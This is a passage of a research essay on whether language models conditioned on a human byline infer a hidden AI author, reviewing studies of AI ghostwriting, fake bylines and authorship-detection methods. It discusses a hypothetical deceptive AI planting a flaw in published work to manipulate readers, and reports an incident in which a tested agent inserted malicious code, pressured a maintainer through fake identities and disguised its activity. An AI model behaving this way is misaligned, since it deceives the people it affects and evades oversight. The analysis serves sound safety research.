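The argument is stronger for an AI that has something valuable to say but no reputation. Readers might ignore its work under its own name but study it closely under Marsh's. If it also wanted to influence people who use language models, it would choose the names they put in their prompts. So the main danger of trusted names is that capable AIs might write under them, and nobody can estimate the prior probability of that from the number of ordinary frauds.

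### Why the hidden author's aims would matter

If the model attributes a note to an ordinary AI assistant, the user loses the benefit of having the model predict a human's writing. The text may have an assistant's blind spots instead of Marsh's, but it could still be useful, and a reader could check it like any other draft.

The result could be worse if the inferred author is a misaligned AI, one whose aims conflict with those of the people it deals with. To predict such an author well, a model has to predict text that serves the author's aims. Hubinger and colleagues describe a prompt for a solution to the alignment problem from a year in the future. For the model, the most probable explanation might be that a deceptive AI published the "solution" to manipulate its readers. The text could be excellent except for one flaw that benefits the AI once people build on the work.

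Even a weak model's imperfect imitation of such an author could contain a deliberate flaw that a tired reader would miss. The flaw could do serious harm in a security protocol or a method for training other AI systems, though it would matter little in a note on naps.

Quality control does not easily remove the problem. A reader who keeps the most convincing drafts selects for persuasiveness as well as correctness, and a manipulative author's drafts would be very persuasive.

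### Do models actually reason this way?

Bayes' rule describes what an ideal predictor would do. A real model might recognise AI-written text without using that in its predictions, or it might have no general representation of an AI author.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested six open-weight base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. The texts were German chat messages, newspaper articles and textbook summaries, each with AI-written counterparts. He used probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, to separate the human texts from the AI ones. He also asked the models who had written each text, and took the relative probabilities of the two answers as their judgment.

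He scored both with d′, which is 0 for chance and negative for a judge that tends to rank the texts in the wrong order. The probes reached median scores of 1.35 for chat messages, 2.66 for newspaper articles and 3.70 for summaries. The base models' own answers ranged from −0.68 to 1.64, and ten of the 18 scores were below zero. The activations therefore contained information that the answers mostly didn't reflect.

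Laubrock also tested how models use priors by telling them that AI had written either 20% or 80% of the texts in the study. An ideal judge's odds that a given text was by AI would be 16 times as high in the 80% version as in the 20% version. The base models adjusted their odds by less than this, and most post-trained models adjusted theirs by more.

Two further results count against the idea that these models have a general concept of an AI author. Classifiers that used only word frequencies did at least as well as the probes, so the probes may have been detecting vocabulary rather than authorship. And when Laubrock applied the Gemma and Qwen probes trained on newspaper articles to the chat messages, they tended to confuse human and AI writing, because features that indicated AI writing in one genre indicated human writing in the other.

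The experiment doesn't rule out this doubt. A model can use a pattern when it continues a text but fail to report it when asked, and an author prompt relies only on continuation. The texts also differed mainly in style. The argument is about results so good that a human was unlikely to have found them, and none of the texts contained one.

Larger models answer the direct question far better. Desai and colleagues gave 72 chat models a sample of 860 documents and asked who had supplied the ideas and who had written the prose. GPT-4o, from 2024, got both right 27% of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2 did so 91% of the time. The success with ideas is especially relevant because an extraordinary note's ideas would be stronger evidence against its byline than its wording. But these models have had post-training, and the prompt told them to find and weigh evidence. The results therefore show that a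 large model can draw the inference when asked, but not that a base model draws it unasked while continuing Marsh's note.

An ideal predictor might also explain the quality without doubting the byline. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a model given extraordinarily good research might infer a world where human research is more advanced, and predict what people there would write. Marsh would still be the author, but with better colleagues and more prior work to build on. Hubinger and colleagues note that this would limit how strange the model's explanations could become, because a human explanation would always have some probability.

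In the worked example, suppose that 1% of the probability for Marsh's own work belongs to a world where sleep research is well ahead of ours, and that she would write the extraordinary note there with probability 0.01. The probability that Marsh wrote the note, given its text, then rises from 1% to about 50%. If the more advanced world accounts for only 0.1%, that probability is about 10%. A small prior for a better-informed Marsh can therefore restore much of the byline's credibility, but the effect depends on how that prior compares with those of the AI explanations, which are also small.

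One commenter on *Conditioning Generative Models* feared that a world in which people behaved very unusually, for example by giving up simulations altogether, would most likely be one that a deceptive AI had staged. Another asked why that was more probable than humans simply having done something odd. The answer depends on how much probability the model learned to give to unusual humans and how much to hidden AIs, which Bayes' rule alone cannot determine.

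## How often does a human byline cover text by an AI?

The more often human bylines appear above AI-written prose in a base model's training data, the less the model will treat a byline as evidence of a human author. The worked example about Helen Marsh's note used invented priors of 4.5% for AI ghostwriting and 0.5% for impersonation and fabricated bylines. Studies of newspapers and medical journals suggest that 4.5% is about right. There are documented cases and a few counts of impersonation and fabricated bylines, but no measured rate.

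### Newspapers and medical journals

The largest study covers the American press. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers put online between June and September 2025. They ran each one through the AI detector Pangram. Pangram labelled 5.2% of the articles as AI-generated and another 3.9% as mixed, meaning that some passages looked human and others did not. The combined rate varied a great deal:

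| Articles | Flagged as partly or wholly AI |
|---|---|
| All newspapers | 9.1% |
| Print circulation above 100,000 | 1.7% |
| Print circulation below 100,000 | 9.3% |
| In English | 8.0% |
| In other languages | 31.0% |
| News in the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal* | 0.71% |
| Opinion pieces in the same three newspapers | 4.56% |

The rate also varied by owner. It was above 15% at Boone Newsmedia, a chain of local newspapers, and below 1% at Hearst, so no single prior suits every newspaper byline.

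The last two rows show a problem with prompts that name a trusted person in a trusted newspaper. Most writers of flagged opinion pieces were occasional contributors, including Nobel laureates, senators and chief executives. Veteran columnists had rates below 0.5%. A famous guest's name was therefore more likely to cover AI text than a staff reporter's name in the same newspaper. The share of opinion pieces that were flagged rose from 0.1% in 2022 to 3.4% in 2025.

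The text under a single person's byline can change in the same way. Russell and colleagues traced the articles of ten reporters, nearly all of them veterans, who each had at least three flagged articles in the main sample. Almost none of their articles from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 were flagged, but 40.4% of those from 2025 were. These ten were among the heaviest users of AI, so the figure is weak evidence about other reporters.

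The researchers checked 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that only seven disclosed the use of AI. Most of the newspapers (186) had no public policy on AI use.

Not every flagged article was ghostwritten by AI. In a mixed article, the AI may have written half the text or only polished some sentences, and the detector cannot distinguish between the two. A human article can also contain AI text that the reporter didn't know about. The *Calexico Chronicle* ran a story that Pangram classified as human-written, but it included a quotation that somebody had probably generated with AI before sending it to the newspaper.

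Medical journals show a similar pattern at lower rates, with more AI text in opinion than in reporting. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) examined 7,251 articles published since January 2022 and classified 195 (2.7%) as containing AI text. The rate was 6.7% for invited commentaries and 2.2% for original research. Only 15 articles disclosed that a language model had helped with the writing, and the detector flagged six of them. In the other nine, either the authors had used the model lightly or the detector missed the AI text.

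Turkish newspapers may have less AI text than American ones. *From Perceptions To Evidence* (2026) trained a classifier to recognise news rewritten by ChatGPT, and estimated that such articles made up 2.5% of its samples from 2023 to January 2026. The rate in January 2026 was about the same as in 2023, which is surprising given the growth in the United States. Turkish newsrooms may have been slower to adopt AI, or the classifier may be worse at recognising newer models' writing.

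### How far to trust the detector

Suppose a detector catches a fraction *s* of AI texts and wrongly flags a fraction *α* of human ones. If it flags a share *f* of all articles, the true share of AI texts is

p = (f − α) / (s − α)

Pangram's makers report that it wrongly flags about 0.001% of human news articles, and a separate evaluation put the figure at 0.08%. Russell and colleagues ran Pangram on 5,029 opinion pieces published before December 2022, so hardly any of the writers could have used ChatGPT. It flagged five, or 0.1%.

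With *α* at 0.1%, false alarms can account for very little of the 9.1%. Missed articles affect the estimate more. If Pangram catches 90% of AI texts, the true share is about 10%, and if it catches only half, about 18%. False alarms matter more where a smaller share of articles is flagged, and could account for about a seventh of the flagged news articles in the three national newspapers.

These results call for caution because at least one author is affiliated with Pangram Labs, which sells the detector. Also, an error rate measured on opinion pieces in national newspapers may not hold for template-like weather reports or other kinds of page. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) used an open Pangram detector on a large sample of web pages. For the years before commercial language models, the raw output gave a substantially higher share of AI text than the researchers' estimate,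 which corrected for the detector's errors and the make-up of the sample.

Russell and colleagues checked Pangram's labels with a second detector, GPTZero, using 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 500 that it had labelled human. GPTZero classified 108 of the first group as human and 10 of the second as AI. The ten matter because Pangram labelled far more articles human than AI. If the same rates held across the whole collection, leaving out the mixed articles, GPTZero would flag about 5.9% of all articles, compared with Pangram's 5.2%, and Pangram would have labelled nearly a third of those flagged articles human. The overall rate is therefore more trustworthy than the label on any particular article.

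### Code under a company's name

An institution's name can also cover work by an AI. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging into its codebase as of May, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

The figure is the share of merged lines that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. It is probably somewhat low, because the attribution system has gaps and the remaining lines include code that other software generated automatically. It comes from the company itself and measures the volume of code, not its importance. Engineers still direct and review much of the work.

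This practice is openly acknowledged, unlike most of the newspaper cases. It concerns code, so it does not show how much of Anthropic's published research Claude writes. But a model that learned of it would have good reason to expect that an AI wrote a program with an AI company's name at the top, even if the program was ordinary.

### Papers by people who never saw them

In *False authorship*, Spinellis (2025) investigated a journal after finding an AI-generated article in it under his name. Many of the journal's other supposed authors were well known in their fields, and some had died before their papers appeared. The fake Spinellis paper had already received three citations.

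The Ethics Blog (2025), written by researchers at Uppsala University, discusses a similar case, in which a journal published an invented study of children with cancer under the names of real researchers. The blog concludes that the journal's owners probably used respected names so that other researchers would pay to publish there. A cheating scientist is a less likely explanation, since he would gain nothing from a paper that didn't list him as an author.

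NBC News' *Academic journals publishing fake AI generated stories* (2026) described a network of fake journals that had published over a hundred AI-generated papers in a few months, some under the names of real professors. One was Vasant Dhar, who studies data science at New York University. He heard from a colleague about the paper published under his name, which had also appeared on his Google Scholar profile.

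In November, *‘AI Slop’ Papers Published Under Prominent Academics’ Names* (Asaf, 2026) reported on another group of little-known journals. *恶劣骗局！AI垃圾论文乱加大佬作者，Hinton、李飞飞、LeCun、吴恩达等中招* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes one paper in detail. Alan Said, a computer scientist at the University of Gothenburg, received an alert about a new article under his name that he had not written. After he complained, the journal's domain registrar told him that the article was gone, but it was still online under another person's name, and two days later under a third.

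The names on these journals' papers include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. All three are known for warning about AI, so a safety researcher might name them in an author prompt. A sister journal alone had published dozens of papers under well-known names.

This number is still small compared with the genuine publications of the people involved, and the fakes are bad. The paper under Said's name had no content at all, according to him, so a brilliant note would still be evidence that it wasn't this kind of impersonation.

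Employers sometimes misuse a writer's name too. IBTimes UK's *Sacked 'Nerd in Chief' Discovers AI Hijacked His Byline* reports that ClickOut Media dismissed Ben Touati, a games journalist, in March 2026. Weeks later, he found five new articles under his byline, with technical tags indicating that an AI had generated them. ClickOut moved the articles to another byline after he filed a complaint under European data-protection law.

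In a similar case in September, Cleveland.com published a story under the name of its reporter Kaitlin Durbin, who was on her honeymoon and had not written any of it (Tobitt, 2026, *AI in journalism*). The website called this an error and reassigned the story to its "Express Desk", which uses AI tools. Tobitt does not say whether an AI wrote the story.

### Authors who do not exist

In 2025 at least six British and American publications ran articles by a freelance journalist called Margaux Blanchard, according to TheWrap's *Publications Including Wired, Business Insider Take Down Apparently Fake Articles*. The stories appear to have been entirely invented. *Wired and Business Insider remove 'AI-written' freelance articles* (Tobitt, 2025) reports that Index on Censorship, a free-speech organisation, also ran one, and that its publisher concluded the article appeared to be AI-written.

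*Wired*'s piece about couples who marry inside online games such as Minecraft quoted several people who do not seem to exist. Tobitt explains in a follow-up, *Wired says ‘AI-written’ story did not have ‘proper fact-check process’*, that the magazine became suspicious when the writer asked for an unusual method of payment. The prose had not raised suspicion. In 2026 the *Mississippi Free Press* discovered a fake columnist in much the same way, when the name on an invoice did not match the byline.

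Other publishers invented authors. Brown Brothers Media, which owns a network of websites, admitted in September 2026 that it had used bylines of people who did not exist, some with false credentials. It said it had stopped in May. Russell and colleagues found a newspaper, the *Argonaut*, whose reporters and articles were all AI-generated.

Text under a false byline is sometimes copied or reworded from the work of uncredited people rather than composed by an AI. The American author Kendzior (2026) found a supposed AI-generated biography of herself on sale under the name of a nonexistent person. By her account, it copied her own book nearly word for word. The Scientist describes fake articles on several preprint servers, which publish papers before peer review. The people behind the articles had reworded real papers, apparently with AI, and credited them to invented authors, probably to inflate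 citation counts.

Language models also tend to reuse the same names for invented experts. La Nación's *Un estudio detectó autores “fantasmas” de IA en publicaciones académicas* summarises a preprint by researchers at the University of Warsaw and Samsung. They found that Claude tends to group Elena Vasquez with Marcus Chen and Amara Okafor, and that Gemini often pairs Aris Thorne with Lena Petrova. They traced 1,655 records of academic works to such fictitious authors.

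This is a problem for anyone who makes up a researcher for an author prompt. A model trained on enough of these pages should treat the name "Elena Vasquez" alone as evidence of an AI author. The problem would be worse if the prompt's writer had asked a chatbot to suggest the name.

Publication dates may be unreliable too. 404 Media reports that many of the papers had false, earlier publication dates on Zenodo, an online repository, and that Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar indexed such author names without checking them.

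### An agent with several identities

In all these cases, people chose the false names or at least published the text. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that an AI system had done so on its own initiative. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber-security test on seven models. In 10 of these runs, AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

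In the most serious incident, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to pressure one of the project's maintainers, a real person, to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When others challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity.

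AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safety filters, so the result doesn't show how often agents do this in ordinary use. The 10 runs also include other kinds of misconduct, and inventing a few accounts falls far short of publishing a brilliant paper as Helen Marsh. But the incident weakens one possible objection to the argument about hidden AI authors, that AI systems would never adopt a false identity unless told to.

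### From published cases to a model's expectation

People discovered most of these cases by luck, through a colleague's message, an automatic alert or an odd invoice. A careful impersonator who wrote well and sent a matching invoice would probably have gone unnoticed. We therefore learn least from these cases about skilled hidden authors, who would matter most for an extraordinary note.

Even a perfect count of AI-written text under human bylines would not give us a model's prior, which depends on its training data. Those data end at some date, and if a developer removed pages that a detector flagged as AI-written, the model would assign AI ghostwriting a lower probability than its actual frequency.

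A model trained on undisclosed AI articles under a reporter's name learns what sort of prose follows that name, even though nothing on the page mentions AI. It learns that bylines can be false from press reports about Margaux Blanchard, which may well outnumber the articles published under that name. Undisclosed articles can therefore change how a model continues a byline without changing its answers to questions about AI ghostwriting.

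### What publishers' rules add

According to Tobitt's tracker, the *Financial Times* learned in August 2026 that Ricardo Hausmann, a Harvard economist, had used AI to condense a draft of his column. The newspaper put a note above the article saying that this broke its code. It prohibits the use of generative AI to write article text, except in special circumstances that need approval.

The *Wall Street Journal* has published no guidelines on AI for its contributors. The investor Stanley Druckenmiller confirmed that he had used AI for an opinion piece there, and said, "My name is on the piece. It's my message." The newspaper defended him. Its opinion editor said the question was whether a piece reflects the author's original argument and whether the author has the standing to make it.

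A byline in the *Financial Times* is therefore supposed to mean that the named author wrote the words, while one in the *Wall Street Journal* is supposed to mean only that the argument is the author's. The *Journal*'s standard might be enough for someone who wants Marsh's opinions, but someone who wants to avoid predicting an AI system needs the *Financial Times*'s, because an AI that drafts an argument can also shape it.

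The stricter rule makes a byline more informative only to the extent that contributors obey it. If a ban cut hidden AI writing from 5% of articles to 1%, the odds that a byline is accurate would rise from 19:1 to 99:1. Nobody has measured whether the *Financial Times*'s ban has such an effect, and Hausmann's column got past the paper's editors. A ban could also lead some contributors to hide their use of AI more carefully.

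Zenodo's requirements are much looser. Anyone with a free account can upload a paper and get a DOI, the permanent identifier that scholars use in citations, so a DOI from Zenodo is almost no evidence that the named author wrote the paper. *False authorship* recommends stronger identity checks for DOIs and for ORCIDs, which identify individual researchers. Such checks would make it harder to publish as Geoffrey Hinton or Elena Vasquez, but they wouldn't prevent AI ghostwriting, because a real researcher with an AI-written paper would pass them.

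## Can one find out which author the model has in mind?

One has to examine a model to find out which author it infers from a given page. One can have it complete a credit line, compare how well it predicts the same text under two bylines, or look for the author in its activations.

### Completing a credit line

The simplest test adds the words "This article was written by" to a document and reads the model's probabilities for what comes next. For Helen Marsh's note, it would go like this:

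1. Put the whole page before the phrase, including anything the model has already generated.
2. Multiply the probability of "Helen" by the probability of "Marsh" after "Helen", because a full name takes several tokens.
3. Do the same for rival answers such as "an AI", and add together different wordings of the same answer.
4. Repeat the test on some ordinary pages to see how the phrase usually continues.

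Adding up the probabilities of different wordings matters because there are many human names. Suppose a model gives 80% to a human author and 20% to an AI. The 80% might be spread over hundreds of first names, none above 2%, while "an AI" alone gets 15%. A program that prints only the most probable answer would print "an AI", although the model gives a human author four times the probability of an AI.

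An early example from Hubinger and colleagues has this weakness. They gave OpenAI's text-davinci-002 the heading "The future of AI" at temperature zero, and it wrote a bland article about lost jobs and other dangers. They then added "This article was written by" at the end, and the model continued with "an AI writer". They took this to mean that, by then, most of the model's probability was on an AI author. But temperature zero shows only the top answer, not how probable it was.

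When Hubinger and colleagues put the same phrase directly under the heading, before any of the article, the model produced "[Sophia]". This is a human name, but also that of a well-known talking robot, which would suit the heading. The researchers suggest that the output may have changed because the model had classified its own prose as the kind an AI produces, or because a credit line near the end of an article is itself a sign of an AI author.

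They caution that OpenAI had fine-tuned text-davinci-002 to follow instructions, which may have biased it towards calling itself an AI. They also caution that the outputs were the same when they repeated the test later that day, but different after a longer gap. Temperature zero should normally give the same answer each time, so they suspected that the model had changed.

Metadata could avoid the problem of where the credit line appears. Hubinger and colleagues describe a suggestion by Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds that developers insert tags with a page's address and date at random points in the training documents. A user could then open a tag anywhere in a text and read the address and date the model predicts. A tag for the author could work the same way. Hubinger and colleagues also propose tagging known AI outputs in the training data, which might reveal when a model is predicting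 another model's output.

A more serious problem is that a credit line is part of the document. If an AI ghostwrote Marsh's note, the page would still credit Marsh, so even a model that assigned nearly all its probability to ghostwriting should complete the line with "Helen Marsh". The alternative prompt "An investigation later found that the real author was" turns the page into a report of a scandal, and in such reports the byline usually turns out to be wrong. The test is more informative on an unsigned page than on one with a byline.

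### Comparing two bylines

A second method measures how much a byline changes the model's predictions. It uses two pages that contain the same passage and differ only in the name at the top. The model reads both, and a program records the probability it gives to each token of the passage. The program then adds up the differences between the logarithms:

log P(text | A) − log P(text | B) = Σᵢ [log P(tokenᵢ | A, earlier tokens) − log P(tokenᵢ | B, earlier tokens)]

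With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and a gain of 0.02 nats makes a token about 2% more probable. If each of 300 tokens gains that much under byline A compared with byline B, the total is 6 nats. Since e⁶ is about 403, the passage is about 400 times as probable under A as under B, even though each token is only weak evidence about the author. With half the gain per token, the ratio would be only about 20 to 1.

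The ratio compares only A and B, so it would still strongly favour A if a third person had written the passage in a style slightly closer to A's than to B's. Subject matter can also skew the ratio. Any passage about naps will favour Marsh over a mathematician, so the test should compare Marsh with another sleep researcher. It also helps to check how much each token contributes, because the name of Marsh's laboratory could account for most of the 6 nats.

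The passage should not be text the model generated under either byline, because text sampled under A will, on average, be at least as probable under A as under B, however little the model knows about A. (The average difference in log probability is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative.) A passage that Marsh wrote and the model has not seen in training would be fairer.

Researchers already use a similar calculation to identify authors, with a sample of each candidate's writing in place of a byline. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method. The researchers first had a model rewrite the texts in a neutral style. They then showed a model both versions of one candidate's text, followed by the neutral version of the disputed text, and measured how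 well it predicted the disputed text's original wording. The neutral version supplies most of the content, so the score depends more on style. The method picks the candidate whose samples give the highest average score.

On three collections of fiction, this method picked the right author 44%, 52% and 72% of the time with a one-billion-parameter Llama model, and 71%, 70% and 89% of the time with an eight-billion-parameter one. On a collection of company emails, it was right about 22% of the time with either model. Miralles-González and colleagues think the poor quality of that collection may explain why the larger model did no better.

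They also found that a sample helped far more with the first few tokens of the disputed text than with later ones. Some of this early gain probably came from showing the model the format of the task. But the model also learns the style from the disputed text as it reads, so the sample adds less later on. A byline should also matter less as the text goes on. If the difference between two bylines disappears after a page, either the model is now inferring the style from the text instead of the name, or the two authors would write that part alike.

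### Looking inside the model

A third method uses a probe, the kind of classifier Laubrock used to separate human from AI texts. To build one for Marsh, researchers would collect unsigned passages by her and her colleagues on the same subjects. They would run the base model over the passages, record its activations at one layer, and train the probe on those activations to separate Marsh's passages from the rest. After testing it on notes left out of the training, they could apply it to a new page token by token and look for the point where the inferred author changes.

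The training passages have to be unsigned, or the probe may learn to detect the name "Marsh". Researchers also need to know how well a probe can do by chance. Laubrock shuffled the labels on his texts and confirmed that his probes then did no better than guessing.

A successful probe shows that information about the author is present, but not that the model uses it, a distinction that *What do your logits know?* (2026) calls well established. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations. They could add the average difference in activations between Marsh's passages and her colleagues', and see whether the model's continuation becomes more like Marsh's. They could then compare the result with the effect of random changes of the same size. Laubrock ran a test of this kind for human and AI authorship, but he measured the effect on the model's answers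 to a question, not on its continuations.

### Naming the author of an unsigned text

All these methods assume that a text contains enough evidence for a model to infer its author. Earlier research usually gave the model a short list of candidates. *Can Large Language Models Identify Authorship?* (2024) tested GPT-4 and other models with 10 and 20 candidates, and most did worse with the longer list. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes a probability-based method that used Llama3-70B to identify who wrote film reviews and blogs, and picked the right author out of ten about 85% of the time. It also describes a method for computer code that picked the right programmer out of hundreds about two-thirds of the time, given one sample from each.

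By 2026, some chat models no longer needed a list of candidates to identify an author. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper writes that Claude recognised her writing in film reviews, a genre she had never published in, and in a college application essay from 15 years earlier. Techdirt's *The Risks Of Anonymity In The Age Of Generative AI* quotes her account of an earlier test, in which Claude Opus 4.7 named her from 125 words of an unpublished draft, while ChatGPT and Gemini guessed other writers. Piper noted that the draft was clearly the start of a political column, which left far fewer possible authors.

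Desai and colleagues tested this on thousands of texts. They gave each model a single text with no candidates, writing samples or web access, and asked for the author's name. The largest collection consisted of 15,136 reviews that 3,342 researchers had written for a machine-learning conference in 2020. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public, so the models could not have memorised the answers. These are the results for Claude Fable 5.2, the best of the five models:

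| Texts | Author named correctly |
|---|---|
| Unpublished conference reviews | 55% |
| Published reviews from *Nature* journals | 78% |
| Reddit comments | 31% |
| Reddit comments by users with over 500 posts in that forum in a year | 69% |
| New papers on language technology (any co-author) | 46% |
| Stories by authors without a profile on the book site Goodreads | 4% |

On the conference reviews, the other models ranged from 5% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to 49% for Claude Opus 5.5.

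The models relied on more than style. For 34 of the papers, Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only five keywords and asked for two researchers who work on that problem. It named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time, compared with 53% when given the title and abstract and 76% when given the full text. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 80% of the published reviews that cited the reviewer's own work, but for only 17% of the rest.

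Style does matter, though. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to disguise the author's style while keeping the content. On a smaller set of private reviews, this reduced Argon's and Opus 5.5's success at identifying the author from about 41% to about 15%. On the papers, Opus 5.5's success fell only from 35% to 31%, presumably because the research itself still revealed who wrote them.

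### When the text contradicts the byline

These results suggest that the body of a prompt can outweigh its byline. This is an inference, because Desai and colleagues tested chat models on unsigned texts, not on texts with false bylines.

It could happen within a few hundred tokens. In the byline comparison, Marsh's full prompt, with a document frame and three genuine notes, gave odds of 50:1 that she was the writer. If the user then writes the first paragraphs of the new note, and their style favours the user over Marsh by 0.02 nats per token, the odds are even after about 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words, because the natural logarithm of 50 is about 3.9. After 300 tokens, the odds favour the user by 8:1, and the model would then be predicting more text by the user under Marsh's name.

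The effect could be worse if the user asks a chatbot to draft the opening. Desai and colleagues found that Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If a base model detects the same features, the drafted opening would be evidence of AI ghostwriting or impersonation, whatever name appears above it.

The user's own words can do harm even if they only partly cancel the byline. At even odds between Marsh and another writer, half of the continuations would come from the wrong writer, and a reader might wrongly conclude that Marsh's name was ineffective.

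### Expert and amateur work

An author prompt can also fail because the text is so good that an AI becomes a more likely author. Hubinger and colleagues proposed an experiment to test whether models make this inference. Researchers would show a model an expert's and an amateur's attempt at the same task and ask whether a human or an AI produced each. They would repeat this for many tasks and check whether the answers match the abilities of humans and AI systems at the time.

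Chess would be a good first test, because a model should give a higher probability to an AI player for a brilliant game than for a clumsy one. For a task at which the best humans still beat AI systems, expert work should make a human author more likely. If the model attributed polished work to AI on both kinds of task, it would be responding to polish rather than ability.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest some variations. Researchers could tell the model that somebody has produced a very advanced technology, such as molecular nanotechnology, and ask whether humans or AIs did it. They could also measure how step-by-step reasoning changes the probability the model assigns to the words "this was written by an AI".

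It is unclear whether anyone has run this exact experiment. The closest studies, by Laubrock and by Desai and colleagues, compared human with AI work, not expert with amateur work. Their results suggest that higher quality could make a text look either more or less human to a model. Most of the post-trained models that Laubrock tested treated long words and low readability in short chat messages as signs of AI, although the AI messages in his collection did not fit that description. Experts often write this way, so their work might look machine-made. But the frontier models that Desai and colleagues tested cited precise technical detail as a sign that a human had supplied the ideas, and experts provide more of that detail.

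A good experiment would have to vary the author's skill without changing the style. Chess games almost meet this condition already, because a grandmaster and a beginner record their moves in the same notation. For essays, one editor could rewrite a skilled and an unskilled writer's essays in the same plain prose.

### Why an answer may not reveal what drives the continuation

Even if a model answers that an AI wrote Marsh's note, it may still predict what Marsh would write when it continues the note, because answering a question about a text and continuing it are different tasks. Laubrock explains that information about a text can reach the model's answer only through the tokens after the text, including the question. When the model continues the note, there is no question, so it may use different information.

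His experiments show that a model's answers can be a poor guide to what it represents. In one, he asked models whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Probes could separate true from false statements almost perfectly in every model, but several base models answered poorly until post-training corrected them. Post-training made answers about authorship less accurate on average. The order of the options also affected the answers. OLMo 2's base model called 89% of the chat messages AI-written with the options in one order, and none of them with the options reversed.

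Laubrock also fine-tuned OLMo 2's base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, both with and without about 2,000 correctly labelled examples of human and AI news articles. The labelled examples improved the model's answers about newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but on chat messages they made it tend to rank human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. The probe results on the texts themselves changed little, so a small amount of training can change a model's answers about authorship while leaving its representation of the text mostly intact.

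The reasons a model gives are not much better evidence. Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it contained a date earlier than modern language models. Yet when Desai and colleagues changed every year in 190 documents to 2026, no more than four of its verdicts on either the ideas or the prose changed, about as many as when they asked again without changing the documents. Piper found that the models' explanations for naming her were "often absolute nonsense", even when the name was right.

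A model may also deny knowing someone whose writing it can recognise. *Claude knows who you are* (2026) reports that Claude said it knew nothing about the blogger who wrote the post, but reliably named him from his writing. Desai and colleagues' data suggest that this is uncommon but real. Of 197 Reddit accounts that Opus 5.5 had identified from genuine comments, it had not rated 31 as familiar when given only the username.

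Recognising authors and writing like them seem to draw on some of the same knowledge. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only the username and forum for each account, asked it to write two comments in that account's style, and then asked it who had written them. Among accounts it had rated as familiar, it named the intended user from at least one imitation 45% of the time if it had identified that user from real comments, and 4% of the time if it had not. A model's ability to name an author is therefore a useful sign that it can imitate them, but does not show that it is doing so on a given page.

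The byline comparison comes closest to measuring that, because it uses the next-token probabilities from which a program generates the continuation. If changing Marsh's name to a colleague's barely alters those probabilities, her name has little effect on the text, whatever the model outputs about who wrote it.

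## What makes a byline harder to explain away?

If a test suggests that the model is no longer predicting Helen Marsh, the user can add evidence that she wrote the note, or ask for a note that needs less evidence. Evidence helps only if it appears more often on her own notes than on pages by somebody else using her name:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | Marsh wrote it) / P(evidence | somebody else wrote it)

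Suppose a colleague's comments appear on half of Marsh's notes and on one in a hundred forgeries. Finding such a comment on a note multiplies the odds that Marsh wrote the note by 50. An endorsement that every forger would include would not raise those odds.

### Independent reports

Hubinger and colleagues list evidence that a user could add to a prompt for an alignment textbook, including news articles from reliable sources, detailed technical analysis by other people, and sightings of the textbook on several days other than 1 April. They meant this evidence to rule out jokes and fiction, and it should do that well because few people write technical analyses of parodies.

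A forger is harder to rule out, because one forger can produce several reports. Suppose three journals report that Marsh wrote the note. If she did, all three reports were certain to appear. If she didn't, there is a 4% chance that a forger planted reports in every journal, and otherwise each journal has a 1% chance of making the mistake on its own. (These numbers are invented.)

| Evidence | Probability if Marsh did not write the note | Odds on Marsh multiply by |
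|---|---|---|
| One report | 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.01 = 0.0496 | 20 |
| Three reports that one forger could produce | 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.01³ ≈ 0.0400 | 25 |
| Three fully independent reports | 0.0496³ ≈ 0.00012 | 8,200 |

The second and third reports make an honest mistake very unlikely, but they don't help rule out the forger, so even a hundred reports could not push the factor above 25. The prompt about Alice in *Conditioning Generative Models* has the same weakness, because an Alice who had taken over the world could have manipulated all ten of the programs and researchers that confirmed her proofs. Reports that repeat a single press release are nearly as bad, even if nobody forged anything.

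A byline is harder to explain away when the evidence for it comes from people with no reason to help a forger. A critical review by a rival laboratory, or citations spread over ten years, would take a lot of work to fake. But citations show only that other researchers accepted the byline, and the fake paper under Spinellis's name was cited three times. Citations also come after publication, so they would look odd at the top of the note itself and belong on a database page about it.

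Even if the reports are varied, the model might treat them all as inventions of the prompt's writer, because they arrive in a single prompt. Hubinger and colleagues consider training a second model to tell real pages from prompts, and then using only the prompts it classifies as real pages. The second model would have to be at least as good at spotting prompts as the first. Users could also leave out anything they can't fake convincingly, but the gaps might reveal that the text is a prompt. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that such disguises would work.

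Another check is to compare several outputs. *Conditioning Generative Models* suggests doing this with its textbook from the year 4000, generating each version from a scenario with slightly different timelines, resources and restrictions. Marsh's note could be checked the same way. If one of five versions reports an effect that the others don't mention, a reader should look at it closely. Agreement is weaker evidence, since all five could repeat a common mistake or come from the same hidden author.

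### Source and date labels

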